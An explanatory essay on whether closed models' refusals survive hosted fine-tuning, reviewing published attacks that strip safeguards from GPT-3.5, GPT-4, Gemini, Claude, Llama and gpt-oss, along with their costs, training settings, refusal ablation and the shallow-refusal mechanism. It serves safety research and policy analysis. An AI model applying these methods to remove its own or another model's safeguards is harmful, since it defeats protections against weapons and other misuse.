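# Hosted fine-tuning and the safety gap between closed and open-weight models

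## Private weights as a safeguard, and what hosted fine-tuning is

Hosted fine-tuning is a commercial service in which the provider of a language model trains it further on a customer's data. The training runs on the provider's machines, and the customer can use the resulting model but never receives a copy. Companies buy the service to get a model that keeps to a house format or handles a narrow task more reliably than with prompting alone. It matters for AI safety because this training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and developers who keep their models private have tended to assume that doing so protects the refusals too.

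A language model consists of a very large file of numbers and a much smaller program that runs it. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what text the model produces for a given input, and training consists of adjusting them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of its two models at 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file. That file fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so anyone who has both can run the model.

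OpenAI published that file, so gpt-oss is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and code. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers can use the model only through a service, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers.

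### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) sorts existing safeguards into four kinds. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by removing documents on biological weapons from its training data. They can also train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), put controls around it, such as external filters that check prompts and answers, and grant or revoke access. Data filtering and refusal training affect the weights, while external filters, account rules and logs of users' requests are separate systems that the provider runs.

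A downloaded model file contains only the weights, so it includes none of the safeguards that sit outside them. A developer may ship a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model on their own machine can trivially switch the filter off. The developer also can't enforce account rules or log use there. OpenAI acknowledges that businesses building on the gpt-oss weights may have to recreate protections that its API supplies, and that OpenAI itself can neither add mitigations after release nor revoke anyone's access.

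A developer also can't take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss, which had more than three million downloads a month.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps refusing them after download, until someone trains it further. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards is called a fine-tuning attack. A successful attack produces a helpful-only model, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

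### The assumption

Keeping the weights private therefore looks like a way of keeping the refusals as well. Set out as an argument, the thought runs:

1. Nobody outside the provider can alter the weights of a closed model.
2. Refusal training is in the weights.
3. Therefore the refusal training of a closed model stays in force.

Dombrowski and colleagues assert the first premise almost outright. They say that threats from modified weights apply only to open-weight models, because users cannot access the weights of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that refusals are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models. This comparison could hold even if the first premise is false. A good deal of policy relies on one claim or the other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an essay critical of restrictions on open models, identifies the removal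 of safeguards by fine-tuning as the main argument for such restrictions.

The argument applies only to attackers who remove a model's refusal training by changing its weights. A model whose refusal training is intact can still give harmful answers, because some prompts ("jailbreaks") get past the refusals without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that open and closed models are both vulnerable to jailbreaks. Once the refusal training is removed, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

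The first premise conflates reading the weights with changing them. Keeping the weights private stops outsiders from copying them, but a provider that sells hosted fine-tuning lets customers change them. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, describes customers updating a closed model with their own data without access to its parameters, and concludes that this moves the risk profile of closed models towards that of open ones. Researchers have used hosted services to remove models' refusals. Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that several of the papers they cite on the danger of tampering with open-weight models ran their tests through fine-tuning APIs.

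A customer's fine-tuning produces a separate variant for that customer and leaves the model that everybody else uses unchanged. The conclusion may therefore remain true of the provider's standard model but not of the variant. This offers little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one variant.

### One job, from upload to private endpoint

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes a fine-tuning job from start to finish. "Supervised" means that the training data are prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The customer writes these pairs in a text file, one per line. The minimum is ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty. The customer uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and sends a request naming the base model, the file, the training method and any optional settings. OpenAI's machines do the training, which takes minutes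 or hours, and the customer can check on its progress. The guide's sample job, on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, makes ten passes over a tiny dataset and finishes in about a quarter of an hour.

When fine-tuning ends, the customer receives a model name that begins with "ft:". Using this name in a request, in place of the base model's name, sends the request to the customer's private endpoint, an address on OpenAI's servers for their version of the model. OpenAI also keeps versions from the last three passes over the data, in case an earlier one works better. The weights of all these versions stay on OpenAI's servers. Google Cloud runs a similar service for its Gemini models and stores the tuned model in the cloud region the customer chose for the job.

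Some similar services fall outside the definition. Crusoe, a cloud company, also trains models on customers' data, but customers choose from a library of open-weight models and can download the finished weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). They are in effect renting hardware to alter a model that anyone could already alter, because its weights are public.

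OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

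### Why fitting new answers can change old refusals

During the job, the provider's software adjusts the weights so that the supplied answers become more probable. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its supplied answer, which the model handles as a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or pieces of words). Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is then the negative log-probability of the supplied answers, averaged over the dataset $D$. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write it as

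$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

A token that the model already expects with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One that it expects with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training brings the total down in small steps, and in its plainest form each step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k),$$

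where the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adapters can change a model's behaviour with less. The software freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a square matrix 2,880 numbers wide, the width of gpt-oss, a rank-8 adapter has about 46,000 numbers to train instead of 8.3 million.

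Fine-tuning updates the weights to make the supplied answers more likely, and the loss has no term for preserving refusals. The same weights also produce the refusals, so the updates can weaken them. How much they weaken depends on how firmly the original training established them, and the evidence suggests it did so rather lightly. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses to a benchmark of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the version without refusal training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Refusal training therefore works largely by making a few opening words more likely. In a fine-tuning attack on the chat model, the largest changes came at those opening tokens, and six update steps raised the rate of harmful answers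 from 1.5% to 87.9%.

That result is perhaps unsurprising, because an attacker's training data directly targets refusals. It is harder to see why harmless data should have a similar effect, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reason to expect that it would not. Near the original weights, the damage to a trained behaviour is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ (the Fisher information matrix) measures how sharply the model's answers respond to a change in each direction. Safety behaviour is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, say $d$ out of $n$. A random change puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions, a negligible share when $n$ is in the billions.

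Training steps are not random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the loss bends training into the sensitive directions even when the first steps avoid them. Early in training, this drift grows at least as fast as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. The basic proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained in the safety behaviour. It also requires a coupling between the new task and the sensitive directions, which some tasks may lack.

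Experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the coupling is common. After training on 100 harmless examples, models that had given almost no harmful answers gave them up to 85.7% of the time, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was comparable whether the training examples were chosen for high gradient conflict with safety, for low conflict or at random, which is evidence against the popular explanation that a few high-conflict examples are to blame. Guo and colleagues locate the fault in the last layers of the network, which turn the model's internal state into words. The internal signal for refusal still builds up after fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for compliance overrides it. This would explain why a handful of safety examples can restore the refusals. Low-rank adapters delayed the collapse in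 their tests, but the protection weakened as the training data grew.

Researchers need a network's weights to measure what happens inside it, so this account of the mechanism comes from models whose weights they had. It plausibly applies to closed models too, since refusal training uses much the same methods everywhere, but that is an inference. If it does apply, a provider cannot keep refusals intact merely by turning away customers with bad intentions.

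### The closed-open gap

Closed models can still be less dangerous than open-weight models, even though refusal training can be undone on a private server. The difference in danger, called the closed-open gap, has three parts, and hosted fine-tuning may affect some more than others.

Turning a safeguarded model into a helpful-only one takes money, time, skill and data. Open-weight models can require very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. But Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run. A hosted service supplies both, so removing the safeguards from a closed model might even take fewer resources.

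Freedom of use is how far an attacker can run the stripped model without anyone monitoring, filtering, tracing or stopping them. With downloaded weights, that freedom is nearly complete. A hosted variant runs only on the provider's servers, where external filters and logs can still work even when the model no longer refuses requests.

The third part is how capable a model an attacker can remove safeguards from by a given route. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), or by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These estimates probably overstate the extra capability an attacker gains from hosted fine-tuning, because they compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, and an attacker can fine-tune only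 the closed models that a provider offers for fine-tuning.

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI use "safety gap" in a different sense, to mean the difference in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and the same model with its safeguards removed. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complies with. If a model scores 70% on the test and complies with 5% of harmful requests, the estimate is 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the estimate rises to 0.665. In the two families of open-weight models they tested, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, this gap was wider in larger models. FAR.AI's gap is a property of a single model, whereas the gap between closed and open-weight models compares two ways of getting access to a model. A closed and an open-weight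 model of equal ability could have the same safety gap in FAR.AI's sense and still differ greatly in what an attacker can do with them once their safeguards are removed.

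## What published tests showed about removing safeguards from hosted models

Fine-tuning attacks on hosted models were cheap from the start. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 88.8% of 330 harmful requests, up from 1.8%. One pass over a popular dataset of harmless instructions also raised the share, from 5.5% to 31.8%, so harmless training data can weaken refusals in a closed model as well as an open-weight one. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack on GPT-4, tested with OpenAI before the company sold fine-tuning for that model. After training on 340 examples, the model answered 94.9% of 59 prohibited requests, up from 6.8%. Of 16 harder requests,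 it answered ten straight away and the other six only after further prompting.

### Nine models from three companies

By 2025 the ten-example attack had stopped working, because providers had improved their screening of training data. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, confirmed this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) and then tried other attacks on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. They ran all their tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and a smaller set on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost more to fine-tune. Screening blocked some of their training jobs for Claude 3 Haiku, but at least one attack got through on every model.

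To measure the results they used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 60 harmful requests in six categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had built it because earlier scoring methods made jailbreaks look much more effective than human judges found them. A second language model (GPT-4o mini, in these tests) reads each answer. It records whether the model refused, $r = 1$ or $r = 0$, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is. The score is

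$$(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}.$$

A refusal gets 0, an answer rated 3 on both scales gets 0.5, and an answer with top marks on both gets 1. An average of 0.5 over the 60 requests could therefore mean that the model refused half of them and answered the rest perfectly, or that it gave a middling answer to every one.

The most effective attack raised the fully tested models' scores to 0.8 or more, close to the maximum. A model can score that high only if it rarely refuses. Other attacks were much less effective. The simplest left GPT-4o at about 0.35, and a researcher who tried only that attack might have concluded that GPT-4o's safeguards mostly held. A low score after a fine-tuning attack is thus weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack may exist.

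Murphy and colleagues also ran several strong jailbreak prompts on the unaltered models, which shows how much the fine-tuning added. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 with every prompt, and the other models scored below 0.5. Jailbreak prompts also often make a model's answers worse. Of the 38 jailbreaks that Souly's team had evaluated, Murphy and colleagues counted only two that achieved meaningful success while leaving the model reasonably capable, and even those two reduced its ability to some extent.

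Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability, so the team gave the four newer OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Three scored about as well after the most effective kinds of attack as before, but GPT-4.1 mini got worse under every kind of fine-tuning. In 2023, Zhan's team had also seen only a small change in GPT-4, from 82.0% to 81.3%. These results make a large loss of general ability unlikely in most of the OpenAI models, but a 570-question sample has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The team reported no MMLU scores for the Google and Anthropic models.

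The published tests also suggest that newer models may be more vulnerable than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash to several of the attacks. This pattern is worrying if it holds, but the evidence comes from a handful of models, and they were almost equally vulnerable to the most effective attack.

### DeepSeek-R1 and closed models on one scale

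Several of the same researchers had already compared closed models with an open-weight one in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's output, and compared it with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, only with jailbreak prompts.

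Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly everything, and Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score at 6% (0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1). Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and seldom refused. The researchers also looked for topics that the models still consistently refused and found none. Even the most frequently refused request got an answer seven times across more than 30 versions of the attack.

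On this measure, keeping the weights private made no visible difference to the end result. The comparison can't show which model's safeguards were easiest to remove, because the researchers adapted the training to each model and gave some of them far more harmful examples than others. The comparison also comes from an interim report, and the full paper that replaced it took its open-weight examples from two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

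### What a compliance score leaves out

One version of the R1 relative scored above 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, which made it look like the most successful attack on that model. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were much worse. They reported a lower-scoring version instead, after checking by hand that it typically gave detailed answers.

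The score could miss this because it measures willingness and clarity, but not accuracy. A confident, detailed set of instructions that would fail at the second step can score 1, and GPT-4o mini may be unable to detect the error. The scoring is also biased upwards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints a version of the scorer's instructions, which say to give a 5 when a response falls between a 4 and a 5. This rule is sensible for a test meant to catch failures, but it makes good answers harder to tell from excellent ones.

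Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT "does not assess if answers were correct or comprehensive", and that MMLU doesn't test harmful abilities directly. They add that once every attacked model is fully willing to help, its ability to help is what matters. This ability is hard to measure because researchers can't try out harmful instructions in the real world, and a public test of sophisticated harmful tasks could itself serve as a manual. Their tests also consist of single questions and answers, so they don't cover models that act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools.

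A correct answer may still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, and what it does add is usually called uplift. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, that evaluators should score willingness and uplift separately, since a model that agrees to help but answers badly fails in a different way from one that refuses. In his organisation's pilot benchmark, two open-weight models complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests after third parties had removed their safeguards. To estimate uplift in a separate test, the team gathered what a competent person could find through web searches in a comparable time and graded how far each model's answer went beyond it.

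*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The test is whether people without expertise write significantly better attack plans with a model than with public tools alone. Experts grade the plans for technical accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which group wrote them.

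Murphy and colleagues made neither kind of comparison. Their results are strong evidence that customers could remove these models' refusals, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models were without them. They call such a model an "evil twin", as capable of harm as the original is of good, which is more than StrongREJECT and MMLU can establish.

### What removal costs with and without the weights

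Researchers disagree about whether keeping weights private makes removing safeguards more expensive, and the published figures don't settle the question. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom wrote the 2023 GPT-3.5 study, concluded that removing safeguards from a closed model was as easy and affordable as removing them from an open one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) holds that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public.

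| Models | Access | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | Under $0.20 for training | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Under $245, including preparation of the data | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Open-weight | Under $200 of computing | *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models | Closed | About $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per job, on average | Murphy and colleagues |
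| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Open-weight | About 15 minutes per job on H100 processors | Murphy and colleagues |

The figures measure different things. Zhan's total includes labour as well as computing. Training accounts for only about $63 of it, and that is an estimate because OpenAI had not yet set a price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The 2025 figures come from a single team but cover models of very different sizes. Fifteen minutes on eight processors is two processor-hours, which would cost $13 at the $6.50 an hour that Zhan and colleagues allowed for an older processor in 2023. That is roughly a quarter of the price of an average job on a closed model, but much of the difference may be because the two open-weight models were small, with about eight billion weights each. Removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight Llama model cost up to $200, more than an average job on a closed model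 two years later.

Neither price would deter anyone with a serious purpose. The time and skill required are also modest, at least for someone who already knows the method. Murphy and colleagues removed GPT-4.1's safeguards in less than an hour, including ten minutes of engineering work. That time excludes the research behind the attack, and an outsider starting from nothing would need much longer.

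The larger difference is how often someone has to remove the safeguards. Once one person has stripped an open-weight model, everyone else can download the result, so most users have almost no work to do, however much the first person did. Hadley notes in CTC Sentinel that stripped versions circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, and both of the stripped models in his pilot came from there. A customer who strips a hosted model gets no file to pass on, so other attackers must usually repeat the process or use that customer's account.

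Attacks on hosted models also go out of date, as the ten-example attack did when providers improved their screening. An attack that works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model will keep working on that copy. Anyone who has the weights can also edit them directly to suppress refusals, which needs no training data but can damage the model's performance.

These differences support the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, if "easier" means easier across all possible attackers. For an attacker who already knows a working method and has access to a hosted service, the difference in cost is small, and either type of model can be cheaper.

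### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model that Murphy's team attacked, dates from April 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku was already old by then. There is less evidence about their successors. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports a fine-tuning attack and compares the resulting model with a helpful-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much more recent model, that had no safety training. On expert-written questions that test for detailed, actionable help with CBRN weapons, the fine-tuned model scored 85.2%, about 95% of the helpful-only version's 89.4%. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 65.7% to 62.6%.

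This is better evidence of danger than a StrongREJECT score, because the questions test specialist knowledge and the helpful-only version provides a ceiling for comparison. But it doesn't measure what a non-expert could do with the answers, and a fine-tuned model's score doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could buy the same training today.

It is unclear whether safeguards can still be removed from the largest open-weight models. According to CTC Sentinel, researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of refusals on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Hadley wrote in July 2026 that nobody outside the company could say how it would respond to the same treatment. Anyone with enough computing power could find out once Moonshot had published the weights. Outside researchers can repeat the tests on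 a closed model only while its provider sells fine-tuning. Most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has already closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

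## Control over training: what providers grant and what they withhold

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train it in any way their hardware allows, while a customer of a hosted service can change only the settings the provider offers. Those settings were enough for Murphy and colleagues to strip the refusals from the closed models they attacked. The controls that providers withhold might still matter, either by making refusals easier to remove or by letting an attacker teach a model dangerous skills it never had.

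### The settings on offer

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three training settings: the number of passes over the data, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. The adapter size determines how many parameters the job trains, and a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. The multiplier scales Google's recommended learning rate, so entering 2 doubles the size of each step. Google advises customers to leave all three at their defaults for a first job. Customers can also save intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints) and have the service measure progress on a separate validation dataset.

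OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced much the same controls, including a checkpoint after every pass through the training data and a way to rerun a job from an earlier configuration. Customers who wanted more had to work with OpenAI's technical staff, who could use additional hyperparameters and other training methods on their behalf in a service called assisted fine-tuning. For organisations that needed a model with new knowledge of their field, OpenAI offered to change the whole training process.

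The table compares these powers with those of someone who has the weights. The last column is a judgement about refusals only.

| Power over training | Hosted service | Downloaded weights | Do the provider's limits make refusals costlier to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Customer's own, within size limits and usually after screening | Any | Yes, if screening works |
| Number of passes | Customer sets it | Any | Hardly |
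| Learning rate | Multiplier on the provider's rate | Any | Hardly |
| Adapter size | Customer chooses, on some services | Any, or no adapter | Hardly |
| Saved checkpoints | About one per pass | At any step | Hardly |
| Training metrics | Loss, accuracy and similar scores | Any measurement | Hardly |
| Repeated jobs | Yes, each at full price | Yes, for the cost of computing | Somewhat, if the attack takes much trial and error |
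| Preference and reinforcement objectives | Only those the provider sells | Any | Hardly |
| Custom loss functions | No such setting | Yes | Hardly |
| Full-parameter training | No such setting | Yes, with enough hardware | Hardly |
| Unlimited steps | No, because of data limits and price | Yes, with enough hardware | Hardly |
| Reading gradients and activations | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Editing weights directly | No | Yes | Somewhat |
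| Merging models | No | Yes | Probably not |

### Why limits on settings protect refusals so little

Several of these settings can stand in for one another. A job with $N$ examples, $E$ passes and $B$ examples per step takes about $K = NE/B$ steps. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so the total distance they travel has an upper bound:

$$\lVert \theta_K - \theta_0 \rVert \;\le\; \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k) \rVert.$$

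Extra passes over the data add terms to the sum that bounds how far the weights can move, and a higher learning rate multiplies the whole sum. If a provider caps one, the customer can often compensate by raising the other. The bound does not account for direction, so a large change to the weights could in principle leave refusals intact. But when an attacker chooses data to weaken refusals, distance is a reasonable rough guide to damage.

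Murphy and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each at five learning rates and with four amounts of harmful data, and measured harmfulness after each of five passes. Harmfulness generally rose with the learning rate and the number of passes. All attacks had similarly limited effects at the lowest settings and scored near the benchmark's maximum at the highest, so the choice of attack mattered only in between. A clever attack therefore seems to reduce the training needed more than it changes how harmful the model finally becomes, at least for models of this size.

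A provider could in theory limit every customer to a few update steps, but six steps were enough to remove most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in the experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues. A service that allowed fewer than six would be of little use to customers; OpenAI's own sample job, for comparison, makes ten passes over its training data.

Limits on adapter size offer little protection either. Murphy's team attacked the Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI service, which tunes them with adapters rather than training every weight, and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the harmfulness benchmark. Access to checkpoints and metrics also makes little difference to an attacker, who can send the finished model a few requests to see whether it still refuses.

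The choice of objective could matter more. Supervised fine-tuning needs a written answer for each prompt. Preference training needs pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers $y$, and training raises their average score under a reward $R$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

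Supervised fine-tuning already produces a helpful-only model from a small dataset, usually with little measured loss of general knowledge. Someone who only wants such a model therefore gains little from reinforcement learning, which removes the need to write example answers, or from a custom loss function, which might preserve more of the model's general ability while removing its refusals.

Hosted customers do pay more for trial and error. Murphy and colleagues ran a grid of settings on each small model, which took 20 training runs per attack because the measurements after each pass came from the same run. At their average of 15 minutes per job, the 20 runs take five hours on H100 processors. Twenty jobs on closed models, at their average of $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours each, would cost $1,000 and take 30 to 80 hours if run in sequence. This difference would matter most for safeguards designed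 to resist fine-tuning, which an attacker might need many attempts to break. A few attempts are usually enough to break ordinary refusal training.

### Editing the weights without training

Some methods of removing refusals are impossible without the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues included one of them, refusal ablation, in their Safety Gap Toolkit, a software package that removes safeguards from open-weight models and measures the result. Refusal ablation finds the internal signal that goes with refusing and alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. It requires no training, so it needs less computing power than fine-tuning. However, it requires reading the model's internal state (its activations) and changing its weights, and hosted services allow neither.

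The team compared refusal ablation with fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Most of the original Llama-3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation left it about the same. Someone with the weights can therefore use ablation to get a better stripped model with less computing, although a more careful fine-tuning attack might narrow the difference in quality.

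The multiple-choice scores did not show this damage. Accuracy on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, hardly changed under either method. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so the stable MMLU scores of the attacked OpenAI models are weaker grounds for reassurance or alarm. Those models may have written worse answers than their scores suggest.

Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, also requires access to those weights. Casper and colleagues list it among the modifications that can impair safety, along with pruning (deleting some weights) and quantization (storing them less precisely). They also note that researchers have not yet tested these methods against safeguards built to resist tampering. Hosted customers can't use these methods, but they have little need of them as long as fine-tuning works.

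In the toolkit's results, model size mattered much more than the method used to remove safeguards. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The toolkit's estimate of dangerous capability is accuracy times compliance. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. With safeguards intact, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so testing only those versions would not have shown how much their underlying capabilities differed.

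### Removing refusals and adding skills

The discussion so far concerns fine-tuning that makes a model willing to comply with harmful requests. Limits on training have quite different effects on attempts to make a model more capable.

The toolkit's estimate helps to separate the effects of compliance and skill. For a model that answers 70% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, raising compliance from 5% to 95% multiplies the estimate by 19, to 0.665. If an attacker then trained the model until it answered 80% correctly, the estimate would rise by 14%, to 0.76. This comparison understates the importance of skill, because a plan can fail at its hardest step, and a model that learned to get past that step would become far more dangerous without scoring much higher on a multiple-choice test.

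Removing refusals also takes far less training than teaching a model hazardous knowledge it never learned. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals in six steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to teach hazardous biology to models of nearly the same size that had never read about it. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The two experiments measured different things with different training settings, so the exact ratio of steps would not hold in general, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

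OpenAI's commercial offer followed the same pattern. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, wanted a model with detailed knowledge of case law. It tried prompting, document retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning before OpenAI built it a custom model, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data and changing every stage of training. This account comes from OpenAI, which sells the service, but it fits the experimental evidence. A customer who could set only the learning rate and the number of passes over the data would have struggled to get the same result.

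Limits on training steps and settings do little to protect a model's refusals, but they could do much more to stop an attacker from adding knowledge or complex skills. The kinds of access that matter for adding these are long training runs, reinforcement learning objectives and full-parameter training, which providers mostly ration or keep for themselves.

The two tasks overlap in places. A model may have a skill that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that training on a few examples, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise performance well above what its developer advertised. Drawing out such a skill may take little more effort than removing refusals. Skills are also dual-use. Training a model to find software flaws for defense also makes it better at finding them for attack, and a limit on training can't restrict one use without restricting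 the other.

### What OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss added

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone with full control over training could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this procedure malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, training the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and far more freedom than any hosted customer has.

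An extra stage of reinforcement learning brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%. This took only mild tuning of the settings, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model on specialist problems while it used a web browser. Scores rose substantially on many tests. The largest visible jump was on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about 0 on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version passed the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The trained version stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on one of the company's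 four biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four further tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the loss of refusals. Neither clearly depends on having the weights. Customers have removed refusals through hosted fine-tuning, and a developer can connect a closed model to a search tool, though training the model to search well is harder to arrange from outside.

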